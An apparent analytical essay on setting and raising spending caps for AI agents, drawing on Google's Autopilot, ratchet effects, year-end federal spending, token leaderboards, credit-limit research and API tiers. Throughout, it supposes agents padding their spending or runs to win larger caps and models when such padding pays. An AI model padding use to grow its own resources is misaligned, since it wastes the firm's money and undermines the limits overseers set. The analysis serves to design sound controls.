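A single extension helps the purchasing agent less than it helps the coding agents. An automatic extension from $100 to $600 would cover the busy day, but the firm's exposure would be the same as under a fixed cap of $600. The coding agents saved money by working more carefully under a lower limit, but a purchasing agent that needs $40 of supplies can't save money that way.

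The arrangement has two other weak points. An agent that can split one job into several tasks could get an allowance and an extension for each, unless they all come out of one total. An agent might also learn, through training or a memory of earlier jobs, that it always gets the extension. It would then plan for 64 turns from the start, and although the maximum would still hold, the saving from seeing a smaller number would probably disappear.

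The incentive changes if an extension carries over to the next task. Suppose each task starts with the limit that the last one reached, and the firm still adds 12 turns after every overrun. After ten overruns in a row, the starting limit is 172 turns instead of 52, and a run that uses all 172 could cost about eleven times as much as one that uses 52. If each extension is instead 23% of the current limit, ten overruns raise it to about 415 turns. The firm can avoid this growth by letting each extension lapse at the end of its task.

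With carry-over, running out on an easy task becomes worthwhile because it gives the agent a larger allowance for a later, hard one. Training that rewards results over a series of tasks could then reinforce overruns, as it can any behaviour that raises a cap.

Raising a limit can also increase use by itself. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained on budgets generally used more steps and tokens when the stated allowance was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. Agents trained only to succeed used about the same amount whatever the allowance. A firm that raises its cap after an overrun could therefore mistake the resulting extra use for proof of need and raise the cap again.

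## If the cap follows past use, does it pay to waste?

A cap that follows past use is appealing because last week's use often predicts next week's better than a person's guess does. Google has tried such caps on its own computers at a very large scale.

### Memory limits at Google

Google runs each service, or job, as many copies of a program on shared machines, and each copy has a memory limit. Engineers who set these limits by hand usually set them high, because a crash from too little memory hurts them more than idle memory does. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets the limits from each job's history instead. When the paper was written, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of Google's resource use.

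Autopilot can work in two ways. The simpler method takes a high percentile of recent memory use (the 98th for most large jobs) and adds a margin of 10 to 15%. Older readings count for less:

weight of a reading = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

The half-life for memory is 48 hours, so a reading from two days ago counts half as much as a new one. Limits therefore rise quickly and fall slowly.

The second method tries every possible limit against the record and picks the cheapest:

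cost of a limit = a × (readings above it) + b × (readings below it) + c if it differs from the current limit

Here a is the harm from running short, b is the waste from idle machines, and c is the disruption from changing the cap. Autopilot runs many versions of this calculation and, for each job, uses the one that would have done best in the past.

Rzadca and colleagues compared both methods with limits set by hand, using 5,000 jobs of each kind over a month. In the table, a job-day is one job on one day. A failure is serious if the system killed at least five copies of the program or a seventh of them, whichever was more.

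| Who sets the limit | Average idle memory | Job-days without a memory failure | Job-days with a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
| Engineer, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simple method | 31% | over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, cost method | 23% | over 99.5% | 98 |

A program is killed as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but it can exceed a soft limit until the machine itself runs short of memory. Autopilot always uses soft limits, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the cost method halved idle memory and cut serious failures by nine-tenths.

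Google did not assign these jobs to the two groups at random, because the owners of large services had to consent to the change. The jobs that stayed with hand-set limits may therefore have been harder to manage. To check this, Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in the same month. Average idle memory fell from 75% to 20%, and job-days with any memory failure fell from 348 to 48. The sample included only successful moves, but the researchers report that most moves succeeded, so the gain looks real.

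To compare limits, Autopilot assumes that a program would have used the same memory under any of them. This is nearly true of web services, because their visitors determine the load. Inflating a job's memory use would also cost Google's teams money, since Google charges them for the memory they reserve and deducts it from their quota. The assumption doesn't hold for agents, at least when they can see their allowance. Those that Lamb and colleagues trained on budgets generally used more when the allowance was larger.

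A rule based on use also responds to a fault the same way it responds to growth. Rzadca and colleagues describe a job with a hand-set limit whose new version had a memory leak, a bug that makes a program take more and more memory. Copies began to crash at about 17:30, and an engineer raised the limit two hours later. Autopilot would have raised it automatically, which they count as an advantage because it gives engineers more time to find the bug. With money, the same response would be harmful, because a purchasing agent stuck in a loop of pointless orders would get a larger allowance for them.

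### From $100 to $12,800 in seven weeks

Soft limits also make it possible to record how much a program needed, because the program can go past them. Under a hard spending cap, the record leaves out any need above the cap. If the purchasing agent needs $600 and has $100, the accounts show $100, and a margin of 15% would bring the next day's cap to only $115. Any estimate of how much more the agent needed, based on those accounts, would be a guess.

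Suppose the firm checks each week how much of its allowance the agent used, and doubles the daily cap if the figure is 80% or more. An honest agent that needs $40 a day uses 40% of its $100 cap, so the cap stays the same. The rule also works well for honest growth. If the business grows and the agent needs $80 a day, the cap rises to $200 and stays there, because $80 is only 40% of $200.

Now suppose that the agent still needs only $40 but pads its orders to reach 80% every day.

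| Week | Daily cap | Daily spending | Daily padding | Waste over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $80 | $40 | $280 |
| 2 | $200 | $160 | $120 | $840 |
| 3 | $400 | $320 | $280 | $1,960 |
| 4 | $800 | $640 | $600 | $4,200 |
| 5 | $1,600 | $1,280 | $1,240 | $8,680 |
| 6 | $3,200 | $2,560 | $2,520 | $17,640 |
| 7 | $6,400 | $5,120 | $5,080 | $35,560 |

At the end of the seventh week, the cap is $12,800 a day and the firm has paid $69,160 for things it didn't need. With a detection lag of three days, its exposure has risen from $300 to $38,400.

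Three weeks of padding cost $3,080 and raise the cap to $800, which is more than the agent needs on its busiest day. More than half of the total waste falls in the last week, so a manager who checked the accounts after two weeks would see only $1,120 of waste, spread over orders that might each look reasonable.

The waste is also larger than the new exposure. The three-day lag in the exposure formula is the time the firm takes to catch obvious misuse, such as a false invoice for something that never arrived. Padding can go on much longer because the goods do arrive and the total stays under the cap. If a fraudster controls the agent and owns the supplier, the padding is already theft, and the larger cap lets them steal more. The firm could then lose $69,160 over seven weeks and another $38,400 in the three days before somebody stops the fraud.

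### When does padding pay?

Whether an agent gains from padding depends on what it gets and what it pays:

d × V > s × W

An agent gains from padding its use if dV > sW. Here V is the value of the larger cap to the agent, and d, between 0 and 1, is how much a later gain counts now. W is the waste needed to win the larger cap, and s is the share of that waste that the firm charges to the agent.

The purchasing agent has no money of its own, so the firm might charge it by subtracting part of the spending from the score used to train the agent or to choose between agents. Suppose the score also counts the $150 the firm loses on each busy day under the $100 cap. Three weeks of padding would remove that loss and waste $3,080. If the firm charges the agent for all of the waste, the agent needs at least 21 later busy days to come out ahead, ignoring the discount. If the firm charges a tenth, three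 busy days are enough. If it charges nothing, a single later busy day makes padding worthwhile.

Agents may often bear none of the cost of what they waste, as when a firm scores them on finished work and pays their bills from a central account. An agent in that position gains from padding its use whenever a larger cap has any value to it.

The incentive to pad also depends on the discount, d. An agent that gets credit only for today's task has a d of zero, so the prospect of a larger cap next week gives it no reason to pad. Training that rewards results over a long series of tasks moves d towards 1. The formula leaves out the chance that somebody notices the padding and punishes it, which would add to the right-hand side.

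Charging an agent for waste is hard because someone has to identify the waste first, and a padded order looks like an ordinary purchase in the accounts. A firm that can't tell them apart can charge for all spending, but this also penalizes necessary orders and may make the agent too cautious. Similarly, Lamb and colleagues' agents finished fewer tasks when they lost points for overspending. Economists have designed credit schemes that discourage padding without this side effect.

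The result also depends on whether the cap can fall. Google Cloud's quota adjuster never requests a decrease, so under a rule like that an agent could pad its spending for three weeks, stop, and keep its $800 cap. If the firm halves the cap after every week of low use, the agent has to keep spending $640 a day to keep the cap, which wastes $4,200 a week. An agent that pays for its waste would probably stop, but one that pays nothing would continue, so a rule meant to recover unused allowance could cost the firm more than leaving the cap where it was.

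### The ratchet effect and the growing bureau

Economists have studied a closely related problem in factories, whose targets central planners often raised after a good year. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models how a factory weighs a higher reward now against harder targets later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole define the resulting ratchet effect as firms producing less than they could to avoid demanding terms in future.

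Suppose a factory has a target of 100 units but could make 120. If it makes 120, next year's target rises to 120 and it can no longer earn a bonus for beating it. If it makes 102, it collects a small bonus this year and probably next year too. The factory hides its capacity and the purchasing agent inflates its need because the figures each produces now determine the terms it will work under later. An agent whose output target and spending budget were both based on last month would have reason to both produce less and spend more.

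The evidence for the ratchet effect is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without competition between workers or between firms, but the effects nearly vanished when either group had to compete. A likely reason is that a rival employer would pay for the ability a worker is hiding. An AI agent usually can't take its work to another firm, so the experiment without competition is the closer parallel.

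*The Ratchet Effect*, a study of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, tested the idea outside the laboratory. Targets rose after good results, but people who had done well saw their next target as easier, so the study rejected the ratchet hypothesis. Presumably the targets rose by less than performance did, which left good performers better off. The pattern was stronger where long-term promises were more credible. A firm might similarly weaken an agent's incentive to inflate its use by credibly promising not to cut the cap after a month of low use.

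The ratchet effect concerns the figures that people report. In 1971, the American economist William Niskanen modeled a government bureau whose head tries to get as much money as possible, because salary, staff and standing tend to grow with the budget. Only the bureau knows what its services cost. It offers the legislature a package of services for a lump sum, which the legislature can only accept or refuse. The budget can then grow until the legislature is barely better off than with no bureau.

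The main objection to Niskanen is that legislatures have more power than he assumes. They can ask what a smaller package would cost, call officials to hearings, compare one bureau with another and cut budgets. Critics have also doubted that officials gain much personally from a larger total budget, and some argue that officials care more about the part they can spend as they like.

Both objections carry over to the purchasing agent. It will not push for a bigger cap unless something in its training or instructions makes one useful. The firm can also monitor spending more closely than a legislature can, because it can read a log of every order. But the log doesn't show whether the firm needed what the agent bought.

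### Loops that did nothing

People have padded their computer use to meet a threshold almost identical to the one in the doubling example. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues on how to share a computing cluster, describes a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they could guarantee a certain level of use, such as 80%. Some users added busy-loops, which are instructions that repeat without achieving anything, to keep the processors occupied.

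If a job needed only 30% of a machine, users could add loops to bring its use up to 80%. The loops had almost no downside for users and got them a machine they didn't have to share, so the condition for padding was easily met.

This anecdote takes up two lines of the talk, with no company name, date or number of users. It is easy to believe, because it comes from specialists in cluster computing and the scheme gives users an obvious reason to cheat. But it can't show how common the practice was, or how many users with dedicated machines had genuine workloads.

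The talk also gives a hypothetical example in which a user overstates what a task needs instead of wasting resources. A cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory. Two users run tasks that each need one processor and two gigabytes, so memory runs out at 50 tasks with half of the processors idle. The scheduling software is designed to keep as much of the cluster busy as possible. If the first user claims to need two processors per task, 50 of that user's tasks appear to fill the cluster, so the software selects them. Ghodsi and colleagues contrast this with a scheme that gives every user an equal share and redistributes whatever any user doesn't want. Under that scheme, users gain nothing by asking for more than they need.

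### The last week of September

Government budgets provide much better data. US federal agencies must commit most of their discretionary funding by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, or return it. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks, and the surge appeared at every major agency.

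A former procurement officer on the West Coast said he used to get a call at nine in the evening every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast. The caller wanted to know whether the officer could use any money in the three hours he had left. The spending data fit his story, since spending on contracts under $100,000 was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the year.

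A rush isn't necessarily wasteful, since agencies may keep a reserve for emergencies and spend it on good projects once the danger has passed. So Liebman and Mahoney also compared official quality ratings for 686 large information technology projects worth $130 billion. Projects with an overall rating below 4 out of 10 received 48.7% of the money for projects begun in the last week of the year, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. The gap was smaller by number of projects, at 10.6% against 5.7%, so a few large failures explain part of the gap in dollars. After adjusting for year, agency and type of project, last-week projects still had more than twice the odds of a lower rating.

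The difference came from the ratings given by each agency's chief information officer. Ratings for cost and punctuality showed no significant gap, but they are less informative because agencies can reset their milestones. Liebman and Mahoney also checked whether quality dropped because the worst contracting offices leave their work until last. The drop was about the same when they compared projects from the same office, although the data on offices were incomplete.

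Agencies have two reasons to spend everything. They lose expiring money if they don't spend it by October, and they may fear that Congress will treat leftover money as a sign that they need less. The second reason is also the motive for padding use under a cap that follows past use. Liebman and Mahoney mention both reasons but don't measure them separately. Their comparison with the Department of Justice suggests that expiry matters a great deal. The department can carry unused technology money into the next year, and it spent only 3.4% of its technology budget in the last week, compared with 9.3% of its other procurement money. Fear of a smaller budget would have given it a reason to rush both kinds of spending. The quality of its late technology projects didn't drop either, but that result rests on a small number of contracts.

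On an ordinary day, the purchasing agent leaves $60 of its $100 daily cap unused, and that allowance expires overnight. Suppose the firm let the agent save unused allowance, up to $500. After nine ordinary days the savings would be full, and the agent could spend $600 on a busy day. Over three days it could spend at most $800, the three daily caps plus the savings, compared with $1,800 under a fixed daily cap of $600. Padding its spending would hurt the agent, because wasted dollars would come out of its savings for busy days.

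The weak point is how the firm responds to the savings. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency has no reason to save if Congress cuts its next budget by exactly the amount it carries over. Likewise, if a manager saw $500 in the account and lowered the daily cap, the padding would return.

### Token leaderboards

In 2026 people padded their AI use. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* describes employees trying to use as many tokens as possible because their employers treat heavy use as a sign of productivity. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by tokens, with badges and titles such as "Cache Wizard" for the leaders. According to BetaKit's *Are you tokenmaxxing?* (2026), Meta reportedly closed it after a news report that the company had used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has also shut down its own leaderboard.

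A leaderboard isn't a cap, since a higher rank brought status but no formal right to spend more. But the other half of the padding condition was met. The companies paid for the tokens and charged staff nothing, so even a badge could be enough reason to pad usage.

There is reasonably good evidence that the leaderboards existed and have since closed, although The Week and BetaKit rely on other outlets' reporting for most of it. The amounts are less certain. The Week puts the top Meta user at an average of 281 billion tokens and repeats an estimate that this might cost "hundreds or thousands of dollars". BetaKit's own estimate for Meta is $180 million for 60 trillion tokens, or $3 per million. At that price, 281 billion tokens would cost $843,000, and even at a tenth of it they would cost more than $84,000, so one of the figures must be badly wrong.

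How people raised their totals is also only partly clear. The Week reports that they ran several agents at once on separate projects or wrote longer prompts, either of which could be real work. The claim that staff left agents running with nothing useful to do remains a rumour, and neither The Week nor BetaKit describes a case of it. No one has published how many of Meta's 60 trillion tokens were wasted.

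In all these cases, people did the padding. Employees set the agents on the leaderboards to work, and somebody wrote the busy-loops. The cases are evidence of how people behave when they are rewarded for use and somebody else pays. Separate experiments test whether AI agents pad their use of their own accord.

By June 2026, however, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping staff use of AI, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). AT&T had begun limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Constantin attributes the change to AI bills, which had reached $7,500 per employee per month at the heaviest-spending firms. Padding probably explains only part of those bills, because agents that call a model many times per job had tripled companies' AI spending even as the price of a token fell.

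A firm that brings in caps after a year of leaderboards has to choose a figure for each person. If it starts from last year's use, the easiest number to find, the employees who padded their use most will get the largest caps.

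## What happened when lenders let credit limits grow?

Credit card lenders were raising limits based on customers' past behaviour long before AI agents had budgets, and economists have measured some of the results. A credit limit is the most a customer may owe on a card. Unlike the purchasing agent, a cardholder has to repay the money. But the lender faces a similar choice, because a higher limit lets reliable customers buy more while increasing how much the lender can lose to customers who don't repay.

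### Start low and raise later

A credit card lender knows little about a new applicant beyond their credit report, stated income and credit score, a number that predicts how likely they are to repay. Once the customer starts using the card, the lender can see how they spend and pay. Many lenders therefore give risky customers a low limit and raise it as this record builds up, an approach known as "low and grow".

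*More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) studies the growth of credit limits using data that large banks report to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The data cover more than 70% of the American card market. Customers with the lowest credit scores started with an average limit of $700, and the average was $2,700 five years later. Customers with the highest scores started at $12,000 and reached about $15,000.

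Part of the growth in limits among customers with the lowest credit scores comes from failed and closed accounts dropping out of the average. In a longer paper, *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare*, Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2025) looked only at cards that were still open in 2024. For the lowest-scoring customers, the limits on those cards rose from $1,300 to $2,300 over five years.

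In a typical quarter, about 4% of credit cards got a higher limit and only 0.5% got a lower one. The bank, not the customer, started about 80% of the increases.

*Consumption Response to Credit Expansions* (Aydin, 2022) describes the rule a large bank in Turkey used to raise credit limits automatically. The bank had to expect a profit from the increase after allowing for the risk of default. The customer needed a good enough risk score, no history of missed payments, and an existing limit below four times their stated income, and had to have consented in writing. A minimum number of months also had to pass after the customer opened the account and after each increase.

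The waiting period and the income test do much to limit growth here. If the purchasing agent's cap could double only every six months, it would take three and a half years to go from $100 to $12,800 a day, compared with seven weeks under the weekly rule. The income test sets a ceiling that rises only with the customer's income, which their card use doesn't affect.

American lenders also respond to how much customers borrow. Bord and colleagues could not see the banks' algorithms, so they compared customers who got increases with those who didn't. Customers who carried debt worth 30 to 70% of their limit from month to month were the most likely to get an increase. Being in that range raised the chance about as much as 60 extra points on the credit score. These customers pay interest, which provides most of a card lender's profit. They got increases at their own request no more often than people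 who paid in full each month.

So a card limit partly follows use, but padding is rarely worthwhile. A customer who borrowed $500 they didn't need to win a higher limit would owe the $500 plus interest. The customer bears the whole cost of the waste, so s is at least 1 in the condition for padding, dV > sW. Only for a customer who doesn't intend to repay does s fall towards zero.

### Why borrowers protect a growing limit

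A limit that grows with repayment gives the borrower something to lose. Albuquerque and Hopenhayn, in *Optimal Lending Contracts and Firm Dynamics* (2004), model a lender that cannot force a business to repay. The business can walk away at any time with the money it holds, but it then loses its access to credit. The lender can safely advance only as much as keeps staying at least as attractive as leaving. In a simplified form:

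d × F ≥ L

Here L is what the borrower could take by defaulting now, F is the value of keeping its access to credit, and d is again how much a later gain counts now.

In the model, a new business owes a large start-up loan, so most of its early profit goes to the lender and it has little to lose by leaving. The lender therefore advances little at first. As the business pays down the loan, its own stake grows, and the lender can safely advance more. The advances stop growing once the business has all the money it can use profitably.

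The prospect of a higher limit can itself give a customer a reason to repay. Suppose each dollar of credit limit is worth 30 cents a year to a customer who looks three years ahead and doesn't discount future value. If the limit will stay at $1,000, future access is worth $900, which is less than the $1,000 the customer could keep by defaulting on a full balance. If the limit will rise to $2,000 next year as long as the customer repays, future access is worth $1,800, so repaying is better.

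Once the limit reaches $2,000 and stops rising, the customer can take $2,000 by defaulting but keeps only $1,800 by staying. The growing limit has postponed the default and doubled its size from $1,000 to $2,000. A lender that foresaw this would not grant the second $1,000. Staying must be worth more than defaulting at the final limit as well as on the way up, so a growing limit needs a ceiling even when every borrower has repaid so far.

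Clementi and Hopenhayn's *A Theory of Financing Constraints and Firm Dynamics* (2006) models a lender that can't see how much a business earns, so the business could have a good year, report a bad one and keep the cash. Under the best contract, a business that reports a good year pays the lender and receives a larger claim on future profits, usually with more credit. One that reports a bad year pays nothing, but its claim shrinks, and after enough bad reports the lender closes it down. A business gains nothing by hiding a good year, because it loses at least as much in future profits as it saves by not paying.

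This contract avoids the problem with charging an agent for all its spending, because the business pays according to its results and loses nothing by making a necessary purchase. But honest businesses with bad luck also lose credit, and the lender closes some that were worth keeping.

Both models assume that the borrower wants future credit because it keeps some of the profits. The purchasing agent keeps nothing, so the firm would have to train it to value the cap. That would discourage the agent from stealing the whole allowance today but would also encourage padding.

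### Higher limits, more borrowing

Gross and Souleles (2002), in *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?*, examined a large set of credit card accounts and found that debt rose immediately when limits did. The response was largest among people near their limits, but people well below them also borrowed more, which would not have happened if they borrowed only what they needed.

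Lenders choose whose limit to raise, and they may pick people who were about to borrow more anyway. *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing people on either side of credit score cutoffs. Banks sometimes set limits by bands of credit score, so nearly identical people get very different limits. In one case, applicants with a score of 714 got an average limit of about $2,900, while those with 715 got about $5,600.

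Agarwal and colleagues found 743 such jumps, averaging $1,472, in records from the eight largest American banks. They compared customers on either side of the jumps, using data on 8.5 million cards. Interest rates, past missed payments and the number of other cards did not change at the cut-offs, so the difference in limits probably caused any difference in borrowing. The table shows how much more people owed a year after opening the card for each extra dollar of limit.

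| Credit score | Extra debt on this card | Extra debt across all cards |
|---|---|---|
| 660 or below | 58 cents | 59 cents |
| 661 to 700 | 47 cents | 46 cents |
| 701 to 740 | 43 cents | 32 cents |
| Above 740 | 23 cents | none |

New cardholders with the lowest credit scores borrowed more because they spent more, not because they paid off old debt more slowly. Those with the highest scores used the new card more but reduced their balances elsewhere, so their total debt did not rise. New cardholders probably respond more to higher limits than the average person would.

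Aydin ran a randomized experiment with the Turkish bank on 45,307 customers whom it had already approved for an automatic credit limit increase. The bank raised the limits of 32,624 of them and held back the increase for the other 12,683 for nine months from September 2014. The increase averaged $1,600, nearly one and a half months' income. For each extra dollar of limit, customers borrowed and spent 11 cents in the first quarter and 28 cents by the third year.

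Aydin found that 72% of these customers already had unused credit at least as large as the increase they were about to receive, and the effect held for people far from their limits and for people with savings. The increases were not a sign of better prospects, since the incomes of people who got them grew no faster over the next three years. Customers had also had time to learn this, because 97% had received earlier increases in the previous four and a half years.

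Economists disagree about why people borrow more when their limits rise. One explanation is that cautious people keep some unused credit for emergencies, and a higher limit gives them more than they want to keep, so they spend part of it. Bord and colleagues suspect that some people struggle with self-control. The extra borrowing makes people better off under the first explanation but can harm them under the second. Neither explanation implies that they needed the money before the limit rose.

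Use of a raised limit is therefore weak evidence that the raise was necessary. Bord and colleagues found that after an increase, the share of the limit that customers used for debt fell at first, then returned to its old level within about six months. Suppose someone with a $1,000 limit owes $300 and the bank doubles the limit. Six months later they might owe $600, which is again 30% of the limit and in the range where increases are most likely. After two more doublings, they would owe $2,400 without any change in their circumstances.

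Similarly, a purchasing agent's spending could rise from $40 to $80 when its cap rises from $100 to $200. Cardholders hold back partly because they pay interest, and an agent that pays nothing doesn't have that reason to. But an agent has no shopping habits, so a figure like 28 cents on the dollar doesn't carry over. Lamb and colleagues' budget-trained agents are more direct evidence that agents also spend more when their limits rise.

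A firm could easily copy the bank's experiment. After approving higher caps for twenty agents, it could delay the increase for ten of them, chosen at random. If the agents with higher caps spend more than the other ten but finish no more work, their extra spending did not reflect unmet need. The firm would also have to track total spending, since an agent with a larger cap might take over orders that other agents used to place, much as the customers with the best scores moved debt from one card to another.

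### Rules against unrequested increases

Several countries now restrict credit limit increases that customers did not ask for. Bord and colleagues report that Australian law has banned them since 2018. Australian lenders can't suggest an increase, but customers can still request one.

The UK ban is narrower. It applies to customers who have been in persistent debt for at least 12 months, meaning they paid more in interest and fees than they repaid of the debt itself. Someone who paid $600 in interest and fees over the year and reduced the debt by $400 could not get a higher limit. Canada requires the customer's consent each time, and EU countries must bring in a similar rule by 20 November 2026. The United States has few restrictions. Lenders must check that a borrower can afford the credit, but this check rarely stops an increase.

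Governments acted because they were worried about people's debts. Lenders earn the most from customers who stay in debt, so they have a reason to raise limits for people who may be least able to handle more debt. Many lenders also run large experiments to find the most profitable rule for raising limits, and such a rule can single out vulnerable people without anyone intending it.

To estimate what the rules achieve, Bord and colleagues built a model in which some people have self-control problems and the lender can't tell who they are. Most increases went to people with these problems, because they carried more debt. Banning increases for customers in debt reduced average debt by about 2 percentage points of income and improved well-being as much as a 1.1% rise in consumption would. People without self-control problems lost a little. The result depends on assuming that some people borrow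 against their own interests. Without that assumption, the ban would mostly limit useful credit.

Bord and colleagues call requiring consent for credit limit increases "less robust" than banning increases for people in debt. The two policies worked about equally well when people knew they had a self-control problem, but when people didn't know, only the ban still helped.

Requiring consent to a higher limit would be even less useful with AI agents. The consumer rules protect borrowers from lenders who want them to borrow more. In a firm, the agent itself may gain from a higher cap, and an agent trained to finish more work would have no reason to refuse one. The Australian rule has the same weakness, because it lets the customer ask for an increase. The British rule would suit agents better, because it blocks an increase when the customer's record shows signs of trouble. A firm could similarly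 refuse to raise the cap for an agent whose spending has risen for a year without any rise in finished work.

### Seven thousand invented customers

Growing limits also attract people who plan to default. In bust-out fraud, someone builds a good credit record, borrows up to every limit and disappears. US prosecutors brought one of the largest such cases in February 2013. *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2013) describes a ring that created more than 7,000 false identities and used them to get over 25,000 credit cards.

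The prosecutors described three steps, "make up", "pump up" and "run up". The ring made up each person using forged documents and a false credit profile. It then pumped up the person's credit by sending false information to the credit bureaus, which collect records on borrowers for lenders. Dozens of sham companies vouched for the invented people who supposedly owned them or worked for them. Some members of the ring created fake lines of credit and sold them to others, which helped to raise the limits on the cards. The ring also added false identities as extra users on existing card accounts, so that they inherited some of the main cardholder's good history.

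Finally, the ring borrowed and spent as much as it could and repaid nothing. Several jewellery shops processed sham sales and shared the proceeds. Confirmed losses came to more than $200 million, or about $8,000 per card and $29,000 per identity. The investigation had run for more than 18 months when agents made the arrests.

The ring manufactured trust by forging its records, so it did not have to repay anything to build them. Trust farming is slightly different, because the farmer has to earn a real record, which takes time and some money. The bureaus were meant to give lenders evidence that borrowers couldn't control, but the ring owned some of the companies supplying that evidence.

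The threat of losing future credit didn't deter the ring either, because its borrowers were invented and it could always invent more. When payment firms shut down its accounts for fraud, it set up new companies and applied again. In the earlier condition, this means F can't be worth much more than the cost of starting over under a new name.

A firm that runs on AI agents could recreate these weaknesses by accident. It might let a new agent inherit the history of an older one by starting with the cap the older agent earned. It might accept another agent's confirmation that a purchase was necessary, although both take instructions from the same source. And if any agent can create helpers that start with a clean record, cutting off an agent that misbehaved achieves little.

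### What lenders have that a firm lacks

Card lending survives a good deal of default, but it relies on protections that a firm may not have over its agents.

Lenders earn interest, which pays for their mistakes. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, the average card issued to someone with a score of 660 or below cost the lender $483 in unpaid debt over five years and still made a profit of $436. A firm earns no interest on what its agents spend and gains only from the work that the spending makes possible. If that gain is 10 cents on the dollar, one $1,800 loss under a $600 cap wipes out the gain from $18,000 of good orders, or 450 ordinary days of $40 spending.

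Interest also explains why lenders like customers who use a lot of their limit. A firm pays for the resources its agents use, so if it copied the lenders' rule, it would reward heavy use without getting paid for it.

Lenders can also go to court. In the New Jersey case, the leader pleaded guilty and received 80 months in prison, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey eventually reported convicting all 22 defendants. A firm can pursue a human fraudster who feeds its agent false invoices, and it may have a contract claim against a software supplier. The agent has no assets to seize and cannot be imprisoned. The firm can retrain the agent, shut it down or lower its cap, but these measures deter an agent only if its training has made the cap matter to it.

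Lenders and firms that use agents are more evenly matched on information. A lender can check a credit bureau for an applicant's record with other lenders, as the Turkish bank did to exclude anyone who had missed payments elsewhere. A firm usually can't see how the same model behaved for other customers, but it can read a complete log of its own agent's actions and test a copy of the agent on invented cases before giving it any money, which no lender can do with a person. This advantage lasts only as long as the agent stays the same, because one version's record may be a poor guide to how its replacement will behave.

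The largest difference is in how losses combine. Suppose a lender has 10,000 customers with $1,000 limits, and each has a 3% chance of defaulting on the full amount in a year. If they default independently, the lender can expect about 300 defaults, almost always between 250 and 350, so a reserve of $350,000 will almost always cover its losses. Now suppose the 10,000 customers are copies of one person, so that they all default together or not at all. The expected loss is still $300,000, but each year the lender has a 97% chance of losing nothing and a 3% chance of losing $10 million.

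Real cardholders fall between these extremes, because a recession can hurt many of them at once. In the second quarter of 2020, when lenders feared that the pandemic would damage their customers' finances, the number of credit limit increases fell sharply. It was the only quarter from 2014 to 2024 in which decreases outnumbered increases.

Agents that run on the same model are closer to the copies. They have different tasks and see different messages, so they won't all fail on the same day by chance. But a false invoice that fools one will probably fool the others, and a fraudster who discovers this can send it to all of them. Using several models would help, although models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses.

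The firm therefore can't treat ten raised caps as ten separate small risks. Raising the caps of ten agents with good records from $100 to $600 a day increases its exposure from $3,000 to $18,000.

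## How do trust tiers raise a cap on the strength of a record?

The standard for moving up a trust tier is usually more public than the formula credit card lenders use to raise a limit, which they rarely publish. It might be money paid, time elapsed, a low fraud rate or a score for good conduct, and each can fail in a different way.

### Buying a higher limit

Companies sell access to AI models through an API, which lets a customer's software call the model. They cap each customer's monthly spending and raise the cap in tiers. The table shows the paid tiers described in OpenAI's *Rate limits* and in Google's and Anthropic's documentation.

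| Provider | What moves a customer up | Monthly caps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5, $100 and $500 in total credit purchases | $500, $5,000, $200,000 |
| Google | A linked billing account; $100 paid and 3 days; $1,000 paid and 30 days | $250, $2,000, $20,000 to over $100,000 |
| Anthropic | Usage history and account standing | $500, $1,000, $200,000 |

At OpenAI, a customer who has bought $100 of credit can spend $5,000 a month, and one who has bought $500 can spend $200,000, or 40 times as much. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an older, stricter list in which the top tier required $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait, and allowed only $10,000 a month. OpenAI later dropped the wait and raised the top cap to $200,000, then halved the payment required to reach it.

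In 2025, Anthropic let customers reach a cap of $5,000 a month by buying $400 in credits. It now states that no deposit or purchase moves an account up a tier. New customers may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its defence against fraud.

OpenAI can probably raise limits quickly because its customers buy credit before they use it. Its main risks are stolen cards and overloaded computers, and it earns more when customers use more. The risk for customers is that a malfunctioning agent's spending can raise the cap that should have stopped it. Suppose a customer's account is on the lowest paid tier and buys more credit automatically whenever it runs low, and one of the customer's agents gets stuck in a loop of model calls. The monthly cap rises from $500 to $5,000 when total purchases reach $100, and to $200,000 when they reach $500.

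The firm therefore needs its own lower cap. OpenAI offers a hard spending limit that rejects further requests and an alert that only sends a notification. Google lets customers cap each project, but Stephen and Babar (2026) warn in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that these caps take effect about ten minutes late and that the customer pays for any overspending in the meantime. Google also limits what some accounts can spend in any ten minutes, to $10 in the lowest paid tier and $200 in the next two. A runaway agent in the second tier would then need at least 100 minutes to spend its $2,000, which gives someone a chance to notice.

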